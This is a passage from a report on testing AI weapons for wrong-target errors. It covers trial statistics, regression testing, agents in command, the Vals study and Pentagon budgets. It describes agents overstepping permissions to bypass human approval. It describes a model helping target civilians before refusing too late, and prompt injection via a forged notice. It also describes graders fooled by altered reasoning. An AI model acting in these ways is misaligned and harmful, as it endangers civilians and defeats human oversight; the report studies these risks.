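- classes of problems, where they predict performance across a whole area of ability;
- natural classes, where they work out which design of model will suit a given kind of problem.

One group of teams develops the theory, and another checks its predictions on models that anyone can inspect, such as the language model Llama. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* describes the contractor's part, which includes software that generates new and unusually difficult test questions, so a model can't pass by having seen the answers in training.

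The programme concerns generative AI (systems that produce text or images), but weapons raise a similar problem. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* page points out that a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. A recogniser that identifies a tank from one angle may likewise fail from another. A theory that predicted such failures would let testers concentrate on the conditions where its predictions were least certain.

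For specific problems, predictions are supposed to fall within 5 per cent of the test value. That would be impressive for a language model, but it is too coarse for rare errors. If a recogniser is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a prediction that it will be right 95 per cent of the time meets the target but implies 50 times as many errors. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a talk on the programme's first year, Patrick Shafto said there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

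### What self-driving cars have established

Self-driving cars are the closest civilian comparison, because developers have tested them extensively on public roads. In the United States, human driving results in roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would need about 300 million miles without a death to show it was at least as safe. Crashes that cause injuries are far more common, so a fleet can measure their rate much sooner. Waymo's own published comparisons report fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have on similar roads. Road miles have therefore provided good evidence about common crashes in particular cities, but weaker evidence about deaths.

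Even this evidence has limits. Steckler notes that Waymo's cars keep to validated roads and still rely on remote operators in the United States and the Philippines to guide them through difficult situations. A low crash rate achieved in Phoenix under these conditions wouldn't carry over to a car with no remote help on unfamiliar roads.

Weapons have no equivalent record. Every mile a car drives tests whether it can avoid hitting people, but most weapons never fire, and those that do may be used in places where their developers have collected no data. A crash also usually leaves a damaged car, witnesses and a police report, while a drone that hits the wrong truck behind enemy lines may destroy itself and much of the evidence. Car makers can use police and insurance records to compare their cars with human drivers, but armies publish little about how often their soldiers attack the wrong target.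 Enemies may also spend months working out how to make a weapon fail, which few drivers would do to a car.

Armed forces could, like car developers, run software without letting it act. A reconnaissance drone could carry an attack drone's recogniser and record which objects it would have attacked. Thousands of ordinary flights would provide evidence without endangering anyone. Someone would still have to find out what the objects really were, and an enemy who saw only unarmed drones might not bother with decoys. Even so, the flights would test the recogniser against real terrain and civilian traffic, which a test range can only imitate.

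Combat could supply some of the missing experience. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, according to Steckler. A soldier told him that if a system goes bad, "we simply stop using it". Steckler thinks this works for cheap drones under human control. It also works best for faults soldiers can see, such as a drone that crashes or misses. If a drone kills the wrong people, the harm that testing was supposed to prevent has already happened, and the drone's users may not find out.

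The Pentagon is moving towards similar methods. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter from two officials on Project Agincourt, an effort to adopt autonomous systems faster: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale." That could be an improvement on paper requirements, since Steckler attributes the Switchblade's poor performance in Ukraine to initial tests that hadn't prepared it for heavy jamming. But a competition that counts only destroyed targets would reward a drone that attacks too readily, so the judges would also need to count attacks on the wrong targets.

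### After the weapon enters service

A trial result applies only to the version tested. Regression tests, which repeat earlier trials after a change to check that nothing has got worse, are necessary even for mature weapons. THAAD, an American missile-defence system that the Army first fielded in 2008, failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020, according to Steckler.

When programmers change a few lines of conventional code, they can often trace which functions the change could affect and concentrate their testing on those. Retraining a neural network can alter millions of its values, so testers cannot identify a part that stayed the same. Strictly, trials run before the retraining no longer support a claim about the network's error rate. A unit that retrained its recogniser every two weeks and wanted 2,995 fresh trials each time would have to run 214 a day.

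Engineers can save effort by running the old and new recognisers on the same stored recordings and examining every case where they disagree. They should withhold some recordings from the developers, who might otherwise tune the network to pass. This method can't show how the new recogniser handles a decoy that the enemy introduced after the recordings were made. It also can't fully test a drone whose recogniser steers it, because a different output early in the flight would have led to different pictures later. Engineers therefore still need some live trials after each substantial retraining, particularly in the conditions that prompted it.

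Investigators would need records of the AI models, versions and significant datasets used in a weapon to work out which earlier trials still apply. Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 require software teams to keep such records for the AI they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These rules concern AI that helps to write software rather than AI inside a weapon.

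Richard and colleagues describe agents whose stored memories alter their behaviour while the version number stays the same, so regression tests triggered by a new release don't run. The paper recommends giving test evidence an expiry date and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would limit each approval to three years. It would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon as approved. An official might see a drone with a retrained recogniser as a minor variant, even though its old error rate no longer applies. Like Directive 3000.09, the bill requires safety tests after changes, which would catch some of these cases.

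Officials sometimes allow a weapon into service before testing is complete. According to ExecutiveGov, the September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons directs them to grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). An interim approval makes sense if somebody will notice when the weapon performs worse than expected, which is difficult when the errors are rare.

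Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, and a change in enemy tactics doubles the rate to 2 in 1,000. The chance of no wrong attack in the next 500 engagements is then 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, compared with 61 per cent at the old rate. A clean record over 500 engagements is therefore weak evidence that the weapon is as safe as before.

Waiting for more engagements can reveal a doubled error rate, but slowly. After 9,000 engagements, the old rate would have produced about nine errors and the doubled rate about 18. An alarm set at 15 errors would sound 79 per cent of the time if the rate had doubled, and 4 per cent of the time if it hadn't. By then, the doubled rate would have caused about nine extra attacks on the wrong targets.

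Armed forces can detect the change earlier by counting events that are more common than the final error, such as operator vetoes. If the share of proposed attacks that operators veto doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, the expected number of vetoes in 500 proposals would rise from 10 to 20. An alarm set at 16 vetoes would sound about 84 per cent of the time after the change and 5 per cent of the time without it. Armed forces could also monitor how often the recogniser abstains or disagrees with a second sensor. None of these measures will reveal an error that the recogniser makes with high confidence and the operator accepts.

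Incident reporting has to catch the remaining errors. Under Directive 3000.09, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees realistic testing of major weapons, must set standards for collecting data after fielding. Reports need to include the operator's intention, the weapon's logs and its software version. Someone must also count the engagements that went well, because the error rate is 100 times higher if ten errors occur in 1,000 engagements than if they occur in 100,000.

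Many errors will go unreported. If investigators discover only a quarter of them, the chance of seeing no errors in 500 engagements after the doubling rises from 37 to 78 per cent. Crews may also keep quiet if they expect punishment. Civil aviation deals with this by giving people who report their own honest mistakes some protection from penalties, and armed forces could do the same for mistakes with autonomous weapons.

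### Who decides what is rare enough

All these calculations need a target rate, and the Pentagon has not published one. Its policy has arguably become less demanding. Paul Scharre (2023), of CNAS, noted that the 2012 directive required testing to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, while the 2023 version requires it to "provide sufficient confidence", which he called softer. The new wording is also more realistic, since no finite number of trials can guarantee how a weapon will perform. But the Pentagon still needs to define "sufficient" with a number, or at least give someone the authority to choose one.

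There is a case for leaving that choice to commanders, who know how urgent a mission is and what will happen if it fails. In a desperate war, a late weapon can lead to more deaths than an imperfect one. However, commanders also benefit from having the weapon, as do the programme office and the manufacturer, while civilians near the target bear much of the risk and have no part in the decision. Commanders would also find it hard to choose consistently if each had to interpret thousands of trial results during a war.

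In civil aviation, regulators set the standard before anyone tests the aircraft. A failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A defence ministry could similarly set a maximum error rate for each class of weapon and use, and let commanders impose stricter ones. The officials who set these limits should not also be responsible for delivering the weapon on time. Congress could review the limits, in secret if publishing them would help an enemy. It has already shown some interest. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revised directive shortened testing.

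People also disagree about which baseline a weapon should have to beat. A human baseline could be lenient. In the Pentagon figures on Maven, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, so a recogniser that was right 90 per cent of the time would beat them and still be wrong once in ten. Analysts' answers normally pass through further checks before a strike, so the fair comparison is between the complete human process and the complete automated one. Human errors are also more varied, whereas 1,000 drones with the same recogniser can all make the same mistake at once.

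The U.S. Senate bill would exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the Secretary of Defense finds it "safer and more reliable" than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. Using existing weapons as a baseline is reasonable, since keeping a worse weapon in service also gets people killed. But the bill doesn't define "safer", and the result of a comparison can depend on the choice of denominator, as it did for Patriot in 2003. The exemption also appears to exclude the weapon from the bill's testing rules, including those for retesting after changes, because they apply only to systems that the bill's general policy covers.

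A weapon with a lower error rate can still cause more harm if armies use it more often. A US intelligence official quoted by Steckler said that computer vision raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. Not every processed target leads to a strike, but if one in 1,000 were wrong, wrong targets would rise from fewer than one every ten days to five a day. This increase would count against a limit on total errors in a campaign but not against a limit on the error rate per engagement.

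Some critics would not accept any errors. No series of trials can show that a weapon meets that standard, because the upper bound of 3/n never reaches zero. Zero is still a sensible requirement for behaviour that engineers can rule out by proof, such as releasing a weapon when its recorded position is outside the permitted area. Other critics object to machines choosing whom to kill even if they never make a mistake. A lower error rate doesn't answer that objection, so it has to be settled separately from the choice of threshold.

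A single rate would also count every unintended engagement equally, although an attack on an empty decoy wastes a missile and an attack on an ambulance may kill everyone inside. Separate limits would make more sense. For example, testers could require fewer than 1 error in 100 encounters with empty decoys, which would take 299 error-free trials to show, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with marked ambulances, which would take 29,956. Most of the ambulance trials would have to use recorded or simulated scenes, so the evidence for meeting the stricter limit would be weaker. Testers would also need to limit missed targets, so that a weapon couldn't pass by hardly ever firing.

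## Where civilian AI safety research fits weapons and where it does not

The errors that civilian AI safety researchers have chosen to prevent first are mostly not the ones that matter in a weapon. Much of their recent work concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) point out that debate about the military risks of these models has centred on whether they could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, armed forces were already using AI to find targets.

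| Need | Civilian AI safety research | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Help for criminals and terrorists, harmful advice, models that escape human control | Attacks on the wrong people or objects, and failures to stop real threats |
| User | Anyone with an account, including people with bad intentions | A trained operator with authority to use force |
| Opponent | Users who talk a model out of its rules, or strangers who plant instructions in web pages | An army that can build decoys, jam signals and study captured weapons |
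| Data | Vast amounts of public text and pictures | Scarce and often secret sensor data, which go out of date as the enemy adapts |
| Computing limits | Data centres with plenty of power | On a small drone, whatever the battery and airframe can support |
| Secrecy | Companies keep their training data private but let the public use the models | Armies keep weapons, targets and errors secret |
| Tolerable error | Varies by product, and people can often correct a wrong answer | No published figure, and nobody can undo a strike |
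| Who may inspect | Any researcher can question a public model, within the company's terms | Mostly officials, contractors and testers with security clearance |

The difference in users affects the research most. A company offering a public chatbot has to assume that some customers want to hurt people, so it trains the model to refuse them. A weapon's operator is supposed to use force, and a refusal at the wrong moment could leave a ship undefended. The operator needs a system that carries out lawful orders but can tell when the object in view isn't the intended target.

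### Refusing a request and recognising a target

Engineers train a model to refuse by giving it violent requests and rewarding it for declining them. This changes how the model responds to requests, but doesn't teach it what an ambulance looks like. Suppose a model mislabels 10 of every 100 vehicles, and training makes it refuse half of all targeting requests. If the refusals are unrelated to whether the label would have been right, the model will make five errors in 50 answers instead of ten in 100, which is still an error rate of 10 per cent. An armed force using a version that never refuses would get the same labels, including all ten errors.

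A study by Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, found problems with both refusal and recognition. About half of the commercial models it tested identified military targets as soon as they were asked, and almost all did so when told it was for a game, according to Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*. The models also regularly mistook civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers for targets, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Many of them marked the school in Minab as a military objective on satellite images taken as recently as 2025, years after a wall had separated it from the neighbouring compound. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, made this error most often.

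In one simulated drone mission, Claude Opus 5.5 helped select four adults, who were either civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children as targets. The model refused to continue only after explosives had struck all six, adding that it was "troubled that I didn't stop sooner". A refusal this late doesn't protect the people already struck, and in a real operation it would leave the commander unsure whether the model would answer the next request.

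Vals recommended new safeguards and training against this kind of misuse. These could stop a public model from answering, but they wouldn't improve the labels produced by a military version that is supposed to answer. The scenarios were hypothetical and some of the images were synthetic, so the study can't show how often the models would be wrong in a real operation. Anthropic similarly replied that the study tested Claude's image recognition rather than its competence in any military operation.

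### Methods that carry over

Uncertainty estimation is the civilian safety research most applicable to weapons. The mathematics of calibration and abstention is the same whether a system recognises tumours or tanks, but some methods are too slow for a small drone. Averaging the answers of ten networks, for example, takes ten times as much computing as running one. Language models present another difficulty because their probabilities apply to the next piece of text, so a model can assign a high probability to a continuation without any evidence that the resulting sentence is true.

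Robustness research has so far given weapon testers better attacks than defences, as DARPA's GARD programme showed, but testers need good attacks too.

Interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs, could help testers decide where to look for errors. One simple technique is to cover parts of an image in turn and see how the network's score for "tank" changes. Suppose covering the tank lowers the score from 94 per cent to 90, but covering the snow behind it lowers the score to 40. The network has probably learned to recognise winter training grounds, so testers should try tanks on other backgrounds and tractors in snow. The technique can't prove a network is safe, because the network may rely on something else in the next image.

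Showing such explanations to operators is riskier, so interpretability may be more useful for testing weapons than for operating them. Richard and colleagues cite research which found that explanations can make people rely too much on a system, especially when the explanations merely make its output seem more plausible.

Civilian evaluation methods, including hidden test questions, repeated trials and red teams, also carry over to weapons. An experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, described by Richard and colleagues, is particularly relevant to weapons that share data. Each of two models gave unsafe outputs less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Testing weapons or agents one at a time could miss similar failures that arise when they operate together, as it might have missed the 1991 incident in which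 a friendly gun fired at chaff.

Safety cases were common in defence before AI companies adopted them. Khlaaf and colleagues note that defence and other safety-critical industries traditionally assess a system against a narrow claim that evidence could disprove. Weapon testers would recognise the format of an AI company's case that its chatbot can't help anyone make a nerve agent, but the case would contain no evidence about target recognition.

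Rules based on the size of a model work poorly for weapons. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose engineers train a drone's recogniser on a million images, using each image 100 times at 30 billion operations per use. The total is 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 33 million times below the threshold, although the recogniser may help decide whom the drone attacks.

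### Language models and agents in targeting

A language model can contribute to the choice of a wrong target long before anyone launches a weapon. Sources quoted by Lyngaas said that AI tools including Claude sifted intelligence data and flagged possible targets for American commanders during the 2026 war with Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven, a platform made by the data company Palantir. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the work previously involved eight or nine systems and that people moved detections between them by hand.

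NDTV's *How Anthropic's Claude AI Helped US Bomb Iran*, an opinion article, complains that nobody has disclosed, or is required to disclose, exactly what Claude did in these operations. The Pentagon is nevertheless extending the approach. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are meant to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options.

An error could start when a language model states something that no source supports. Models sometimes do this, partly because their training rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose an officer asks a model to summarise ten reports about a building. One report mentions a convoy on a nearby road, and the model writes that a missile unit uses the building. A second agent copies this into a target file, and a third adds coordinates and suggests a bomb. The officer who reviews the file finds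 that every page agrees, because all the pages depend on the same invented sentence.

Richard and colleagues describe how an error can seem more credible each time an agent passes it on. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains the shared picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. When the watch changes, it hands over observations and its own inferences without marking which are which. The crew of the Vincennes came to accept the label "possible F-14" in much the same way. One remedy is to attach the original report to every statement in a target file, so that the reviewer can check the few facts that make a building a target.

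An agent could also choose the wrong target because it misread an instruction. Suppose a commander tells it to "clear" a road before a convoy arrives. A staff officer would probably know whether she wanted traffic diverted or enemy vehicles destroyed, and could ask if he didn't. The agent might choose one meaning and build a plan on it. If it changes its priorities halfway through, the commander may not know whether it is responding sensibly to new intelligence or has misunderstood her. Richard and colleagues warn that lower-level units would then receive new tasks based on the mistake.

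The Pentagon has looked for software to do this kind of interpretation for weapons. According to a Bloomberg report cited in the same NDTV article, Anthropic bid in January 2026 for a contract to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It proposed that Claude translate a commander's intent into digital instructions, but the Pentagon rejected the bid.

An enemy can cause a misreading through prompt injection, which is planting instructions in text that a model will read. Agents fetch documents as they work, and a language model can't reliably separate information from commands. A forged supply notice might include an instruction for any AI reading it to list a certain clinic as a headquarters. A format check wouldn't catch this, because the notice would be an ordinary document with an extra sentence.

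An agent might also overstep its mandate if its tools let it do more than a commander has authorised. For example, an agent that is only supposed to recommend reconnaissance flights could order one if its account on the tasking system allows that. If the same account could move a target from "proposed" to "approved", the agent could bypass the human check. Richard and colleagues cite tests in which many leading models broke their constraints under pressure, and newer generations were not reliably safer. Better training may reduce such behaviour, but giving the agent an account that can't approve anything is safer.

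### What testers could measure

Richard and colleagues' August 2026 paper on agents in command and control proposes ten claims that testers should try to support with evidence. The table lists them in plainer terms.

| What testers would try to show | One way to measure it |
|---|---|
| The agent works within a stated role and setting | Sample scenarios from a written description of permitted missions |
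| They can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks right | Grade each source, tool and step as well as the result |
| Software blocks forbidden actions | Try to make the agent break rules that a separate program enforces |
| They can tell a real change from ordinary variation | Repeat identical tasks and compare later runs with earlier ones |
| They can find the cause of a change | Replay recorded runs, altering one memory or input at a time |
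| A correction spreads in time | Correct a fact and time how long any agent keeps using the old one |
| A group of agents behaves as tests of its members predict | Test the whole group in several arrangements |
| They can observe how agents communicate | Alter messages slightly and record the effect on the recipient |
| They can trace an error to its source | Insert known errors and follow where they go |
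| They can detect new group behaviour | Monitor changes in tool use and coordination |

Corrections to targeting data need to spread quickly. An intelligence officer might learn that a barracks has become a school and update the database, but a planning agent may still hold an old summary that lists the building as a barracks, and another agent may have copied that summary. If a strike can follow a proposal within 20 minutes, a correction that takes an hour to reach every agent is too slow. A faulty record reportedly contributed to the Minab strike, and agents with long-term memory could keep using such a record after someone had fixed the original.

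Detecting a change in an agent's behaviour takes many runs. Suppose an agent proposes a target outside its orders in 4 of 200 identical runs before deployment, and in 11 of 200 a month later. If nothing had changed, chance would produce an increase that large about 6 per cent of the time. If testers had done 2,000 runs before deployment and found the same 2 per cent rate, the probability of such an increase by chance would be about 0.5 per cent. Testers therefore need a large baseline before the agent enters service, because they can't collect one later.

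Language models can grade thousands of runs cheaply, but Richard and colleagues cite good reasons not to rely on them. In the first expert-labelled benchmark of such graders, none performed well on every kind of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who could influence that reasoning might therefore hide a bad plan from the grader.

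The paper is more useful as a research plan than as evidence that agents can be made safe. It draws on 26 official and technical documents and a dozen interviews, but its researchers tested no agents, and many of its proposed methods are unvalidated in military command. It also doesn't cover how to measure whether a person can supervise the agents, which it calls the largest gap. None of the ten claims addresses how often agents propose wrong targets, such as schools, so a force could collect evidence for all ten and still not know that rate.

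### The case against commercial models, and the case for them

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that commercial foundation models aren't fit for critical military work. When the Pentagon awarded four contracts for such models in 2025, she told DefenseScoop that, judging from public evaluations, the models would probably fall short of the usual defence thresholds. She added that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the awards had allowed. She considers independent assessment a core requirement for military systems because a company's own claims aren't enough.

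In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones. In defence engineering, "safe" should mean that a system meets a stated limit on risk in a stated use. A company might call a model safe because it refuses dangerous requests, and an official could mistake this for evidence that the model is suitable for targeting.

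Khlaaf argues that commercial models give an enemy more ways to attack. If a military model is based on a public one, the enemy can practise attacks on the public version. Khlaaf and colleagues add that attackers can recover training data or copy a model by studying its answers, so keeping the model's files secret offers limited protection. A vendor can also change a model's behaviour. In 2025 xAI altered the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok, which then praised Adolf Hitler. *Mind the Gap* concludes that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial models altogether.

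The claim about thresholds is hard to check, because the Pentagon has published no error threshold for targeting and the public evaluations didn't test targeting. But the burden of proof should be on those who want to use the models, and current policy makes that burden hard to meet. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy sets a goal of adopting new models within 30 days and allows test waivers. To show that a new model proposes fewer than 1 wrong target in 1,000, testers would need 2,995 error-free trials, or about 100 a day for 30 days, and they would have to start again with each new model.

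Separating military from commercial AI would not be enough to prevent errors, since Patriot was built for the military and still misclassified aircraft. Lavender, an Israeli system that was not a language model, scored people in Gaza as possible militants and was wrong 10 per cent of the time, according to the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national-security AI is the main statement of the government's case for commercial models. It directs agencies to adapt commercial and open-source models from many suppliers, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Commercial models improve quickly, and adapting one should cost much less than training a comparable model. They can also search and summarise more material than staff could read, which might reveal that a target file is out of date.

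The memorandum addresses some of Khlaaf's concerns about vendors. It requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a model the government relies on. A government-controlled copy would have protected users from a sudden change like Grok's, but it would also have kept its original faults until someone installed and tested an update. Using several suppliers would let the Pentagon replace a poor model, but it would protect less against shared errors, because models trained on similar public data may make the same mistake.

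The Pentagon's case is strongest for tasks where people can quickly check the result, such as translating a document or finding a report, and weakest for proposing targets, where checking may take as long as doing the work without AI. Khlaaf's demand for independent testing is therefore more persuasive than the case for a complete ban on commercial models. A model might fail those tests for targeting and still be useful for other tasks.

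### Two meanings of "reliable"

In their 2026 dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon both argued that Claude was unreliable, but for opposite reasons. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has said today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to power such weapons, meaning they make too many mistakes. The Pentagon worried that Claude might refuse to work during an operation, and in March it excluded Anthropic from its supply chain.

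On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, 2026). The majority found it reasonable to fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The evidence included that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms of use (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

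The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage. A California judge had sided with Anthropic in a related case in August. In November the government opposed Anthropic's request that the full appeals court rehear the case, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

Under Directive 3000.09, a refusal and a misidentification would both count as failures, but only a misidentification can cause an unintended engagement. The court had to decide whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable and did not have to determine how often Claude refuses lawful requests or misidentifies targets. Testers would need to measure the two rates separately, because removing refusals could make a model more dependable in the Pentagon's sense while leaving its rate of misidentification unchanged.

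A vendor can measure both rates in its own laboratory, but it needs military test results to know how its model performs with secret data and real operators. Whether Anthropic received such results for Claude does not appear to be public. The standard test methods that the June memorandum ordered must account for classification, and the White House will review them before any publication. Even if officials publish the methods, they may keep the scores secret. Without those scores, a vendor would have little evidence about whether its model is ready for a military task.

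### Why the gap persists

Secrecy keeps the people who develop safety methods from getting the data they would need to test them. A university researcher may have a better way to calibrate a recogniser but no access to recent military images. A tester with clearance may know which vehicles the recogniser confuses but be unable to publish the result, so other developers can repeat the mistake.

Some researchers refuse military work, perhaps because they object to weapons in general or fear that a more accurate weapon will be used more often. Better recognition does make a weapon more attractive to its users. But if everyone with these concerns stays away, the people who remain may be less inclined to question a weapon's error rate.

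Other researchers take military money but avoid thinking about weapons. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines Pentagon calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and argues that describing work as "basic" research gives scientists "moral wiggle room", even when the call mentions battlefield uses. Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Pentagon, classed an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as "non-weapons" research because the university itself had put no weapons on it. This way of thinking may also discourage safety research, because studying how often such a vehicle would attack the wrong people would mean admitting that it might be armed.

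Publication rules and incentives favour problems that outsiders can examine. Carnegie Mellon normally requires that its researchers be free to publish military-funded work, though it allows exceptions. This protects academic openness but steers researchers towards public datasets. A method that scores one point higher on a familiar benchmark can become a paper within months, but a young researcher who spends months finding out why a recogniser confuses two vehicles in classified images may have nothing to show an employer.

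Contract terms can also obstruct this research. Anthropic said that the examples in the Vals study clearly broke its rules and that it bans users for such behaviour, according to NDTV. The rules are meant to stop attackers, but an independent researcher measuring targeting errors could also lose access unless the company made an exception. Under the June memorandum, government agencies are to end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies, according to Crowell & Moring. A vendor might therefore hesitate to warn against a particular use if officials could see the warning as an attempt to restrict them.

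Congress may make some of the missing information available. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to keep records of target-selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Civilian researchers would benefit only if they could see some of this material. Officials could remove locations, dates and unit names and still release the type of object, the system's label for it, the system's confidence and whether an operator caught the mistake.

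## Who pays for this research and what is missing

The Pentagon asked Congress for $343.7 billion for research, development, test and evaluation in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Some of that money would pay for work that makes AI weapons less likely to attack the wrong target. No single budget line covers this work, so nobody can look up how much the Pentagon spends on it.

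### Why no budget line shows it

Budget officials sort money by weapon, agency and stage of development, not by the accidents it might prevent. A drone programme usually pays for its own trials, so the cost of checking whether its target-recognition software confuses tractors with tanks may be in the same account as the cost of testing its engine. Much of the work also serves both performance and safety. A better infrared camera helps a drone find more tanks and hit fewer tractors, and there is no principled way to divide its price between the two.

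The same problem makes budget cuts hard to interpret. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would cut nearly $137 million in research and development money from the Air Force's programme for drone "wingmen", according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The cut could mean less testing, slower design work or neither.

The Pentagon's lists of AI projects have had gaps. In 2022 GAO found that the department's AI plans did not fully describe the resources they needed, and that its inventory left out classified work. The Pentagon issued a new AI strategy in November 2023, which satisfied GAO's recommendation on strategy, but a strategy does not allocate money. By February 2026 officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026). They thought the true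 number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). To add up what each project spends on testing, an auditor would first need a complete list.

Money from one-off spending laws is even harder to trace. In 2025 Congress gave national defence about $152 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law funded broad purposes and particular weapons without the usual report linking each provision to a budget line. The Pentagon wanted to get most of its 2027 funding for autonomous weapons through the same procedure.

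### A partial tally

The table lists public figures relevant to the research. They include requests, contracts and staff numbers from different years, so their total would be meaningless.

| Who does the work | Public figure | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, on defences against deception (GARD) | $10 million requested for fiscal 2024, nothing for 2025 | The cost of the whole programme |
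| DARPA, on attacking military AI in the field (SABER) | About $12.6 million in three contracts | Other contracts, and the government's own costs |
| Test ranges | Part of more than $7.5 billion in a House bill for hypersonic weapons and test infrastructure | How much goes to ranges, and how much of that suits AI weapons |
| DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing | 46 posts after a 2025 cut, down from 94 | How much staff time goes to AI weapons |
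| The Pentagon's responsible-AI division | Three of ten posts filled in February 2026 | Its budget, and what the rest of the AI office spends on testing |
| Weapon programmes | Inside each programme's development budget | How much they spend on preventing wrong engagements |

The last row may well be the largest. If the rule of thumb for guided weapons holds and testing takes 15 per cent of development costs, a drone programme with a $500 million development budget would spend $75 million on tests, about six times the value of the three SABER contracts. But much of that would go on showing that the drone flies, navigates and explodes, and a programme office has no obvious reason to pay for research that would mainly help other programmes. Tests of how one service's drones behave near another service's guns could easily end up with no sponsor, because neither programme is responsible for the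 problem.

The House Appropriations Committee's figure for test ranges is large because hypersonic missiles fly very far and very fast, and testing them takes long stretches of empty sea or desert. A target recogniser instead needs to be tested around villages, farm machinery, livestock and people who are not targets. More money for ranges could therefore do little for the physical AI testing that Cummings recommends.

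In 2025 the British government promised at least £400 million a year for a new body, UK Defence Innovation, and 24 NATO members back a €1 billion investment fund for new technology. Both sums cover far more than AI, and neither shows how much goes to preventing attacks on the wrong targets.

### The weapons money, and what Congress did with it

Spending on the weapons themselves is easier to find. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon organisation set up in late 2025, started with $225 million, Trimble reported in *Debrief*. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it, about 243 times as much. That request was part of more than $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons. Officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that this total would be the Pentagon's largest investment in them so far.

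Only $1.0 billion of the $54.6 billion DAWG request was in the regular budget. The Pentagon asked Congress to provide the rest through reconciliation. The defence policy bill that the House passed in July, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version and the House Appropriations Committee's spending bill each included the $1.0 billion and left out the rest. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) lists the whole request among the biggest losses from leaving out reconciliation money, but the Congressional Research Service's breakdown shows that the $1.0 billion remained.

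Senate appropriators proposed more money in November. Their committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the armed services, as part of $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. If the $3 billion comes on top of the original $1.0 billion, the total would be about 18 times DAWG's starting budget but only 7 per cent of the request. The two chambers would still have to agree on a figure before the bill could become law.

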